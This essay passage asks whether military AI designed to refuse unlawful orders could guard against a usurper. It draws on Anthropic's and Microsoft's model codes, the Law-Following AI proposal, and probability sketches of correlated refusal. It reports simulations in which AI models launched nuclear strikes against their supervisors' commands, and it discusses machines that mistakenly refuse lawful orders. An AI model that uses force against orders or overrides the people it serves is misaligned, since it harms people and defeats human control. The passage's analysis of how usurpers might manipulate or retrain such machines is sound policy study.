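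People who fear tyranny more than murder may accept the risk of letting citizens own military drones. But the risk is greater than it was with muskets in Madison's time, because a man with a musket had to stand close to his victim and took a long time to reload. If citizens are to have military drones at all, it would be safer for a state defense force to store them and train the pilots, as the states once kept cannon in public stores.

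### Machines that refuse

A different approach is to build refusal into the federal machines. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its AI model Claude. The constitution observes that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens to cooperate. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic makes the request, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

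In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make a related proposal that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. The alternative is what they call an "AI henchman", which is loyal but breaks the law whenever that helps its employer. A human official knows that he may go to prison for obeying a criminal order, but an AI system has no such fear, so its designers must make it refuse.

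Refusal designed into machines could be stronger than human refusal. A soldier who refuses an order risks being the only one, but if one machine refused, every machine running the same software would refuse too, so a usurper could not isolate a few objectors and carry on with the rest.

But the same uniformity means that if one machine obeys, they all obey. If twenty specialists each independently had a one in ten chance of refusing, all twenty would obey only 12 percent of the time. Twenty machines with the same software and the same chance of refusing would all obey 90 percent of the time, because they would all make the same decision.

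Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers. This helps less if a usurper does not need every machine. Suppose that three suppliers each provide a third of the force, and each supplier's machines have a one in ten chance of refusing. The chance that the whole force obeys falls from 90 percent with a single supplier to 73 percent with three. But if two of the three groups are enough for a coup, the chance of getting at least two rises to 97 percent. Several suppliers would restrain a usurper better if the machines that refused could also stop the others, but that would require machines that fight each other on their own judgment. Sahoo and Shenk add that systems with a common origin share errors, and that even separately written programs fail together more often than they would by chance.

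Forethought points out that leaders of past coups offered legal and moral excuses, and that a usurper with powerful AI advisers could search for the excuse most likely to convince the machines. Machines trained to follow the letter of the law might accept a loophole that no human officer would take seriously. Someone with access to the software could also try thousands of arguments on it before attempting a coup, a rehearsal that is impossible with human soldiers.

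### Who decides which orders are unlawful?

Armed forces have strong reasons to dislike machines that can refuse orders. Suppose a machine refuses 90% of unlawful orders but also mistakenly refuses 1% of lawful ones. If only one order in ten thousand is unlawful, the machine will refuse about 110 lawful orders for every unlawful one it stops. Its commanders will learn to treat each refusal as a fault and will soon ask for a way to override refusals, which a usurper could also use.

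Some mistakes would be dangerous in themselves, such as refusing to defend the country against a real invasion. The machines might also use force against orders. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report simulations in which AI models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. The simulations were games, and companies have since replaced the models used, but the results show that disobedience can lead to more violence as well as less. Designers could reduce this danger by allowing machines to decline to use force but never to use it without an order.

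In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and the completion of its task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, an article in THE Journal that month. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

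The two companies disagree less than these descriptions suggest. Anthropic also wants Claude to put safety first for now, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight, because training might have given Claude flawed values. A model could decline an order and still let people switch it off. Both companies think building a machine that nobody could correct would be too dangerous.

If people can correct a machine, a usurper may be able to correct it too. He could shut down a fleet that refused his orders, install different software and give the orders again. Replacing an army of human soldiers would take far longer. Designed refusal would therefore delay him, and the delay would be longer if more people had to help change the software. Forethought suggests dividing the work of training among separate teams and keeping a digital fingerprint of the approved software in several places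 so that others can detect a change. It also suggests requiring several officials to authorize large military operations by AI.

Whoever trains the machines must also tell them what counts as unlawful, and the law is often unclear when it matters most. Judges took sixteen months to settle whether the President's call-up of the Guard in Los Angeles was lawful, and their rulings conflicted along the way. A machine that followed the latest ruling would have reversed itself whenever the courts did. Following the latest ruling may be the best anyone can ask of a machine, but it would let a usurper who controlled the courts control the machines too.

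Obeying the law does not always protect liberty either. In the 1850s, a law-following machine would have helped federal officers return people who had escaped slavery. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude is meant to consider whether power is legitimate as well as whether an action is legal, which leaves more room for conscience. That would help if Anthropic had taught Claude to judge legitimacy well, but it gives a private company great influence over judgments soldiers once made themselves. The constitution also covers only the Claude models that Anthropic offers for general use. A government that disliked its terms could buy from another company, as the Pentagon did after Google left Project Maven, or train its own model.

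### What Madison would have recognized

Citizens with cheap drones would come closest to restoring the numerical advantage Madison counted on, because millions of people could own a useful weapon. But they would lack the officers and local governments that he thought mattered even more. State defense forces could supply those, so volunteers flying simple drones under a governor's command would most closely resemble his militia. The states would still have to act together, and drones would not help fifty governors agree on whether a President is a tyrant. The Federal Farmer's warning would also apply, because a state that neglected its drones for a few years would still have a list of volunteers, but the drones' batteries would no longer work.

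Machines designed to refuse orders might well prevent many attempts to seize power, because most would-be usurpers will not control the software completely enough to remove that ability. They would offer no protection in the worst case, which is the one Madison set out to answer. He supposed an army entirely devoted to the federal government and argued that the states would defeat it anyway, so his argument did not depend on soldiers refusing orders. The automated equivalent is a force whose ability to refuse has already been removed by the usurper. Only a force outside the federal government's control could help against it.
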